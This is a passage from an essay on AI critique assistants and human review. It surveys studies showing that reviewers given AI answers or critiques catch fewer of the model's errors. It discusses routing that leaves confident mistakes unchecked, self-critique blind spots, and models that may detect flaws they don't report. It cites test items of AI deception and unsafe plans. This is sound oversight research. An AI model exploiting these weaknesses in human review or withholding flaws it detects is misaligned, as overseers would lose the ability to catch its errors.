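*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* is one of the most encouraging studies. In it, 66 law students checked debt-collection cases. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average legal requirement, and they gained most where they would otherwise have had to search long documents. The assistant checks a fixed list of seven requirements and gives a recommendation on each, with quotations from the case file. Because the list is fixed, the assistant can't leave out a requirement, though it can still wrongly pass one. Where a team knows in advance what requirements good work must meet, a checklist like this may be safer than asking a critic for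 whatever flaws it notices.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which AI models rate teaching videos. Its developers planted mistakes in the ratings and asked experts to verify the ratings. The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. They changed their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The AI produced ratings rather than critiques, so these figures can't be used as estimates of *u*, but they show that experts explicitly asked to check an AI's output can miss more than half of its mistakes.

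*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people over months, through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments. The code changes they reviewed hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. No critic was involved, and some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. Still, these results suggest that an experiment lasting an afternoon could overestimate how hard people will search for errors after a year.

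Workload could have a similar effect. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot Reviewer. Human-written changes got through review faster, but project maintainers at first faced a sharp increase in submissions. Xu and colleagues studied workload and speed, not bugs that escape review, but maintainers with more changes to approve presumably have less time to look for what the critic missed.

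Even very large trials can leave open what happens to the errors the critic misses. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a trial at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that covered more than 20,000 reviews of scientific papers. The AI commented on the reviews people had written, not on the papers.

A small planned trial described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closer. In this pilot, 50 students will each finish and lock a review of their own. Some will then get AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same length of time. Giving both groups equal time is a good choice, because anyone given another half hour might find more problems. If the researchers also report separately the problems the AI feedback missed, they could measure how many of those problems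 the students still find.

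## What reviewers do when the assistant is wrong

Researchers have better evidence about answer assistants, which suggest answers instead of listing flaws. When a question has a known answer, researchers can easily compare what people do when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 416 people, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Help from a model hardly changed how often people were right overall, but people with that help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes than people without it.

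### Two kinds of help

The items came from eight datasets that resemble the work of overseeing AI. For example, people had to decide whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Other items were factual questions and reasoning puzzles. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models often got wrong.

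The participants were crowd workers with experience of AI tasks. Some worked alone, and others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled these answers and hid the model's confidence in each, so that people wouldn't simply choose the one with the highest confidence.

For another group, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and were supposed to fill in the rest themselves, but often there was nothing left to fill in. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks.

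Three people judged each item under each condition. Their most common answer was right on 62.5% of items when people worked alone, 61.7% when they had candidate answers, and 64.5% when they had subtasks.

### Splitting the average

These averages combine two quite different situations. Accuracy given a right model is the share of items people get right among those the model also gets right. Accuracy given a wrong model is the share they get right among those the model gets wrong. If *m* is the share of items the model gets right, then

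overall accuracy = *m* × (accuracy given a right model) + (1 − *m*) × (accuracy given a wrong model)

Sonnet, answering by itself, was right on 65.3% of items, and Gemini on about 63.4%.

| Items | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini right | 77.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
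| All items, subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |

For Sonnet, the parts add up like this:

- Alone: 0.653 × 76.2 + 0.347 × 36.7 ≈ 62.5
- With candidate answers: 0.653 × 83.5 + 0.347 × 20.6 ≈ 61.7

Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. People working alone would get 127 of those right, while people with Sonnet's candidate answers would get only 71 right. The group with Sonnet's answers would offset most of that 56-item difference by getting 48 more of the items Sonnet got right, so the average falls by less than a point.

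Human oversight is meant to catch the model's mistakes, so those 48 extra right answers don't make up for the 56 lost corrections. The model had already answered those 48 items correctly. Someone who copied Sonnet every time would be right on 65.3% of items, more often than any of the three groups, but would correct none of its mistakes.

The extra right answers have some value, because a reviewer who overrules good work causes needless repairs. With subtasks, people would correct about 53 fewer of Gemini's errors per 1,000 items but would get 73 more items right where Gemini was right. That is a net gain if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but a net loss if missing an error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good answer. The ratio is probably far higher when the error is a deceptive message or a dangerous plan.

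Individual people's judgements show the same pattern, so it doesn't come from combining three votes. When Shi and colleagues gave each dataset equal weight, candidate answers lowered individual accuracy by 12.6 points where Sonnet was wrong and raised it by 10.7 where Sonnet was right. Subtasks lowered it by 10.8 points where Gemini was wrong and raised it by 17.5 where Gemini was right.

The averages also combine very different effects across tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that call for a web search. The assistant couldn't search the web on those questions, although the version of Sonnet used to label items "right" or "wrong" could. People must therefore have received some bad advice on items labeled "Sonnet right", so the table may well understate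 how much wrong advice hurts.

### Unsafe plans and ignored alternatives

In the household robot tasks, people working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed, unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. At those rates, out of 100 such plans, people would approve about 10 alone, 19 with candidate answers and 15 with subtasks. With help, they were more accurate on safe plans, as one would expect if the help made them more willing to approve plans.

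Sonnet approved tasks too readily. Among tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people working alone refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

Offering several answers, so that people can choose another if the model's favourite looks wrong, didn't protect well against the assistant's errors. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another answer on the list was right. Among people who chose an answer from the list, only 11% picked the right one when judging deception, and only 16% when choosing between chatbot replies. Both tasks have two options, so guessing at random would have done better. The questions themselves may have been misleading, but people working alone did much better on the questions Sonnet got wrong in general.

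People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the written reasons probably swayed them. In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot's answer assumed the user was male, but it then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive. Sonnet preferred the answer that the chatbot had told the truth. Its list also included the right answer, with a reason that pointed to the earlier assumption. Two of the three people who saw the list chose the wrong answer.

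In another case, people followed the wrong answer even though they doubted it. A trading agent bought shares after tips from an insider and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The three people working alone correctly said the report wasn't deceptive, with 50% to 75% confidence. All three people with candidate answers said it was deceptive, with 25% to 50% confidence. The researchers picked these examples because the help made a large difference, so the examples show how the help can mislead people but not how often it does.

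### Would different people explain it?

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the people who had help may have differed from those who worked alone.

Differences in ability between the groups are unlikely to explain the main result. People with help did worse where the model was wrong but better where it was right, and a less able group would have done worse on both kinds of item.

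The result for unsafe plans is weaker because all the unaided judgements about robot tasks came from just 11 people, who made about 175 each. If those 11 happened to be unusually cautious, they would refuse more plans, both unsafe and safe, which would produce the same pattern even if the help had no effect.

An experiment on judging tutors avoids this problem because every participant tried every condition, in random order. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's verdicts, which were right 80% of the time, sometimes came with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The table shows how often people were wrong when GPT-4's verdict was wrong.

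| What people saw | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict, highlighting and written reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Wrong verdicts led people to make more mistakes. Adding written reasons made this worse, while highlighting had no significant effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy overall, and both made people slower. Each decision took only around 6 to 13 seconds, though, and each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition.

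The trained tutors followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often than the crowd workers, but they also overruled more of the correct ones and were less accurate overall. Experience seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI but not much better at judging when it was wrong.

### When the model is already unsure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found less harm from wrong suggestions. The researchers showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on 122 questions where the model had little confidence. They chose these questions because they expected human judgement to be most useful there. Some of the researchers later worked on the study by Shi and colleagues.

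The suggestions raised overall accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the 46 questions that GPT-5-mini got right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on the 76 that it got wrong. The smaller gain of 5.3 points could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 13.

People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. But the accuracy figures show that the AI's help was useful when the model was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong, so they don't show overreliance if that means doing worse than one would alone.

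The choice of questions may explain why Shi and colleagues found a large loss instead. In the earlier study, people working alone correctly answered only 19% of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong, so they had few correct answers to lose. Shi and colleagues also included questions that a model got wrong confidently, and a model probably writes more convincing reasons for those answers. If a team sends people only the cases where the model is unsure, the most persuasive errors may never reach them.

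After reading the questions, Xu and colleagues concluded that a suggestion helps when it makes the right answer easier to check. A correct suggestion turned a wrong majority answer into a right one on 24 questions. Ten of these were about long stories, where people could use the suggestion to work out what to look for in the text. On another 15 questions, both suggestions were wrong, and people who would have been right alone accepted them. Eight of these were factual questions that call for web searches. Checking a suggestion on such questions can take as long as answering from scratch, so people are tempted to accept it.

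### When a critic's complaint is false

A critic's report can mix correct and incorrect complaints. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked critiques that AI judges wrote about the work of AI agents. For one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, precision was 60% on data-analysis code and 58% on retail customer service. A reviewer with such a report has to reject about two in five complaints and also look for flaws it missed.

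Reviewers' accuracy when a critic is wrong has two measures: the share of spurious complaints they reject, and *u*, the share of unflagged errors they still find. Reviewers could do well on one and badly on the other.

People will probably reject a false complaint more often than a false answer. A complaint about code, such as the false one about `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, is often easy to test. Whether a chatbot's message is deceptive is a matter of interpretation, so a person who finds the model's reading plausible can't run a test to check it.

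Accepting one false complaint may also do less damage than adopting a wrong answer, because the reviewer may still reach the right decision about the work as a whole.

In both OpenAI experiments, people working with critics rejected many of the critics' complaints. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of the developers surveyed said they dismiss or flag inaccurate AI comments. That figure doesn't measure how many inaccurate comments they recognize. In the same survey, 46% were often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower.

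On the other hand, a complaint is a written reason to think something is wrong, and written reasons made wrong verdicts more persuasive in the tutoring experiment. In three of the four wrong verdicts in each condition, GPT-4 faulted praise that was fine, much as a critic does when it makes a spurious complaint. Unlike most critics, GPT-4 also gave a verdict, but its mistakes are among the closest available comparisons.

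People may not check a complaint even when they can. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment could inspect the code behind every comment but still kept most of the issues that ChatGPT raised, although many were valid. A busy reviewer may find it quicker to make a suggested change than to investigate the complaint.

Subtle mistakes are harder to catch, even for people who have been told to look for them. The experts in the *EduPanel* study, who knew that the AI could be wrong, caught 55% of planted errors when the score was off by four points on a five-point scale, but only 29% when it was off by two. They also rejected 10% of the scores that were about right. Reviewers may therefore be less likely to notice when a critic slightly exaggerates a real problem than when it invents one.

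### When the critic leaves something out

The loss of corrections seems more likely to carry over to errors a critic doesn't mention, because the reviewer has no complaint to test. Like a critic, the mammogram software didn't offer answers, and readers who used it fell furthest behind unaided readers on the cancers it hadn't marked at all.

A critic that finds nothing wrong with an unsafe plan can also lead the reviewer to approve it. Such a critic gives no argument for approval, so it may be less persuasive than Sonnet's written reasons, but then the reviewer has no faulty argument to notice.

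Help can also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong subject. Xu and colleagues tried splitting questions into subtasks too, with GPT-5-mini combining the finished subtasks into a final answer. One item was a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get someone to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned it into 10 subtasks about gardening, including weeds and how to keep cats away. None of them covered the actual question, which was whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got all 17 deception items in the test wrong.

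A critic could do something similar with the file-path function by making five accurate complaints about naming and error messages. The reviewer could confirm all of them and never think about security.

A small test with a real AI critique suggests that critiques can also make people's overall ratings more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper from the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages were close, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the new ratings varied much less. With one paper and four people, this could be chance, and people working from the same short text would probably agree more anyway. But if the critique left out whatever led one reviewer to give the paper a 3, an editor could not tell from the new ratings that anything was missing.

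## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and when

A team can change how reviewers use an assistant without changing the model behind it. For example, the team can hide the assistant's verdict, or hold back all its comments until the reviewer has looked at the work alone. Researchers have mostly tested these choices with answer assistants and with software that flags possible problems, so applying the results to critique assistants takes some guesswork.

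### Ten ways to show a fact-check

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of what to show reviewers. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. People recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

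The assistant was a version of Gemini that the researchers trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

This made it easy to show some parts of the output and hide others. One group of raters worked alone, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

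The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant's verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

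(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but did a lot of harm when it was wrong. Also showing the AI's confidence didn't solve this problem.

A quotation can still be useful when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A rater might notice that the quotation is about a different year or contradicts the sentence being checked. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so picking out the relevant passages seems to have mattered.

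The opposing arguments didn't help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect raters may have ignored them, because this display had twice as much text as the next longest. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version might have more effect.

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the overall benefit of the quotations is less certain. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with working alone, and only the quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, at least one would produce a result that strong about 19% of the time.

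Every kind of help also made raters slower, and those given only search results took the longest. Paying people more for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they answered at least 80% correctly. With this incentive, unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters on those sentences.

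### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers therefore tried a routing rule that accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the people's vote.

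| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw search results and quotations deciding the uncertain cases | 91.3% |

Without the quotations, routing improved accuracy by less than two points because only about 15% of the sentences went to people. Routing also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so it may work less well on new ones. Shi and colleagues had less success on their safety-related tasks, where the best routing rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

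Routing also means that people don't see the AI's most confident mistakes. The percentages above imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, 111 of them in the uncertain sentences. The other 125 were in sentences that no person would check under this rule. That may be acceptable for labelling a large set of training data, but not for catching a deceptive message or a serious security hole. A team that uses routing should probably have people check a random sample of the confident cases too.

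### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues later ran more tests with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at checking facts. The raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones. On the uncertain sentences, the search results and quotations no longer gave a detectable improvement, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

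This is probably because practised raters could already find most of what the quotations showed. They were also probably right more often on their own, so following a wrong verdict was more likely to make them give up a correct answer. Similarly, the better readers in the mammogram trial had more to lose from relying on the software.

Practice may also account for some of the 91.3% result, because that test was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In the later round, routing did almost as well with unaided people (90.3%) as with people who saw the quotations (90.5%).

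Experience seems to protect people against some kinds of bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists examined brain scans, some of which had AI marks where there was no aneurysm. Inexperienced radiologists rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. Very experienced radiologists rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way.

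A false mark is much like a spurious complaint, so this is encouraging for teams with expert reviewers. But experts did much worse when the AI suggested a complete rating. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Among very experienced readers, accuracy was 82.3% when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

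A display that helps new reviewers may no longer help them a year later, so a team might give new reviewers fuller explanations and show experienced ones only the evidence.

### From fact-checks to critiques

None of Jain and colleagues' raters read an ordinary critique, so what follows is inference. Each complaint in a critique usually combines evidence with an explanation, a judgement of how serious the flaw is, and perhaps a suggested repair. The fact-checking results suggest showing the evidence first and hiding the rest until the reviewer asks for it. The evidence could be a quotation from the work, a failing test or a source that contradicts a claim.

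For the file-path function, the display might contain four items:

- **Task:** refuse any file outside `/safedir`.
- **Code:** the line with the `startswith()` check.
- **Test:** request `/safedir_backup/keys.txt`.
- **Result:** the function opened the file.

The reviewer can see what went wrong without being told that the code is "insecure" or that the critic is 95% confident. The team can still use that confidence to decide which complaints to show.

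This format would also expose some false complaints. If a critic wrongly claimed that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets past the check, running the test would show that the function refused the request, and software could drop the complaint before anyone read it. A test can itself be wrong, though, so the reviewer still has to compare its expected result with the task.

Some complaints, such as that a report ignores part of the question, can't be checked with a simple test. For these, the critic could quote the requirement and the passage that comes closest to meeting it. The reviewer would find this harder to judge than a failing test, but easier than a paragraph explaining why the report is inadequate.

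Hiding the verdict works less well for a critic than for a fact-checker, because quoting a line in a list of complaints already implies that the line is wrong. It also doesn't help the reviewer find flaws the critic missed. When the critic finds no problems, the display could list the files the critic opened and the tests it ran instead of showing that verdict. A reviewer of the file-path function might then notice that the critic never tried a symbolic link. But a long list of passed tests could also reassure the reviewer more than it should.

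Removing only the conclusion from an argument probably isn't enough. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some people saw advice that gave the argument or calculation but not the answer it led to.

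People who got this indirect advice were better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad, but they took much longer. They also tended to use good advice less, and the overall balance between following good advice and bad advice didn't significantly improve. A plain reminder to verify the advice improved that balance on the logic questions, but not on the jars. The experiment used only two logic questions, and people may start to ignore a reminder they see every day.

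Suggested repairs also create extra work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which an AI wrote code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these changes, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The team then collapsed the AI's changes in the reviewer's view. Doing the same with CriticGPT's `commonpath` suggestion would let the reviewer decide whether the flaw is real before considering whether the repair fixes it.

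### Reviewing before reading the critique

Better evidence can help reviewers judge the complaints they see, but they may still stop looking for other problems. The developers Tufano and colleagues studied mostly commented on lines that the supplied review had already flagged. That is a good reason to show the critique only after reviewers have written down the flaws they find alone. They would then read the critic's complaints and revise their list.

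This is an example of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before accepting a quick answer. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested different ways of timing an AI's suggestions on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to remove, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

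| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also used correct suggestions less. The figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

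The three forcing steps gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting or asking for help. People also tended to resist wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked less and trusted less. A team that judges its review process by how much reviewers enjoy it could therefore choose a less effective one.

A first pass might also help reviewers keep their skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop. The paper also draws on a test of whether seeing evidence before the AI's answer helps people later judge new claims without AI, but the result was inconclusive.

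### What a first pass costs

People who have already made up their minds may be reluctant to change them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's flags from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the flags and could revise.

On findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who went first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% and the others 96%. Both the differences and the groups were small. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, even though they had initially disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand. Almost half of the AI's flags were false, so it made sense to ignore many of them, but the radiologists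 ignored nearly all of them, so the AI contributed very little.

Doctors in another experiment were more willing to change their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customized GPT-4. Some used the AI from the start. Others wrote an assessment first, and the AI then gave them a written comparison of its view with theirs, which may be more persuasive than a flag. In this second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors read the AI's response.

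Overall scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Both groups scored higher than doctors without AI, who averaged 75%.

The AI in this trial also seems to have copied from the doctor's notes, although the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen the notes. When it hadn't seen them, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A team that wants an independent critique should therefore run the critic without the reviewer's notes and hide the result until the reviewer has finished.

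People may rely too much on their existing confidence when deciding whether to accept advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer fell by 42%, after controlling for whether their answer and the AI's were right. Bad advice can still sway people who have made their own judgment first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their first assessment towards the AI's, whether or not that made their answer better. The AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure.

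The team-recall formula gives a rough idea of how open to complaints reviewers need to be. Take a critic with 72% recall and a reviewer who finds half of all errors alone, whether or not the critic flags them. If the critique comes first, assume that the reviewer accepts 90% of the true complaints and finds only 21% of the other errors, as in the estimate for developers who started from ChatGPT's review. The team then finds

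0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.21 ≈ 0.707

If the reviewer goes first, they find 0.50 of the errors alone. The critic then flags 72% of the half they missed, which is 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36 of all the errors. If *b* is the share of those new true complaints that the reviewer accepts,

team recall = 0.50 + 0.36 × *b*

Going first is better if *b* is above about 57%. If *b* is 90%, the team finds 82% of the errors. If the reviewer accepts only 5%, as the radiologists did, the team finds 52%. Adding a bug to a list is probably easier than reversing a diagnosis, so *b* may well be high for critiques, but these experiments didn't measure it.

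Going first may also take more time. Doctors who went first took about a minute longer per case than those who didn't, though the difference could be chance. In a separate experiment, radiologists who went first took no longer than the others.

A first pass without the assistant could be counterproductive when the reviewer has too little time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay giving a reasoned decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the session, and some not at all. People who started alone wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but people who had the chatbot from the start did better when they had 10. A chatbot that helps write an essay is quite different from a critic, but a reviewer with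 five minutes for a large code change may also have too little time to benefit from starting alone.

A first pass without AI comments also takes away help that many reviewers use. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 93% of 2,590 developers had seen comments from an AI review tool on changes they were reviewing. Of those asked how they responded to AI comments, 57% said they used them to understand the change or guide their attention. A team could give reviewers a neutral summary of the change at the start and hold back only the criticisms, though a wrong summary could mislead them too.

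Letting reviewers ask for the critique is less intrusive than showing it automatically. For one tool in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), developers acted on 12.8% of the comments they had requested and 6.8% of those that appeared automatically. People probably ask when they already want help, which may explain the difference. Some reviewers will never ask, and they will miss the errors that only the critic would have found.

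For pathology, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends an independent first reading, followed by AI marks that the pathologist can switch on and off. A software team could reserve this procedure for changes where a missed flaw would do serious harm, such as code that controls access to files. The reviewer would need enough time to search properly and should save their findings before opening the critique. If two people review the change, one could start with the critique while the other searches without seeing it, so that it doesn't influence both searches.

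## Choosing which model criticises

A team also has to decide which model writes the critique. It can use the model that did the work, a different model, or several critics together. Using the same model is convenient because a company that already pays for a coding agent can ask it to review its own changes. But the model may miss a problem while writing the code and miss it again while checking it.

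### Letting a model check its own work

The argument for self-critique is that checking can be easier than producing, for models as well as for people. A model may have to explore many approaches to write a correct code change, but it needs only one input that makes the program fail to reject an incorrect one. OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, which writes the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Saunders and colleagues found that their larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries than smaller models did of theirs, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to fault.

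A model that is good at producing answers isn't necessarily good at checking them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to judge solutions made them much better at it, including when the solutions came from other models. Training them only to solve problems barely improved their checking and sometimes made it worse.

Checking also loses its advantage when it requires solving the same problem again. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a new session. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model's odds of approving a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own than when it was another model's, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easy each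 model's errors were to accept. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they made the same or a compatible mistake 79.0% of the time.

OpenAI's figures may reflect a similar problem. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known issues in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Both explanations could be true, because if Codex fixes the bugs it can detect while writing, only those it can't detect will remain. Having another company's model review the same changes would help show how much of the difference comes from shared blind spots.

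A model that scores low on checking its own work doesn't necessarily have a blind spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble spotting errors in Gemini's maths solutions, so those errors may simply have been subtle. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. Using a different model as the critic is therefore not much help if that model is too weak for the work.

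Other results are mixed. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), four of six audio models judged their own reasoning less accurately than other models', and two judged their own more accurately. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports almost no difference in recall between a model and its rivals when they judge the same answer. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), Ghafouri found that models' apparent favouritism towards their own family disappeared after accounting for the type of error.

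These last two studies used seeded errors, which may not match the mistakes models make on their own, and this may explain part of the disagreement. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning about school maths problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, although the mistake remained in their reasoning. When the models made mistakes naturally, the paper's published figures imply that the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases. Natural mistakes probably occur on harder problems, which would account for some of the gap, but a test with seeded errors could still make self-critique look safer than it is.

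### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't report

A model may have information about a flaw that never appears in its critique. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing three abilities of the same model on a common scale, the quality of the answer each one leads to:

- **Generating.** The model writes one answer.
- **Discriminating.** The model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
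- **Critiquing.** The model writes two answers and criticizes both, and the researchers keep the one whose critique a person considers less serious. An invalid critique counts as the least serious.

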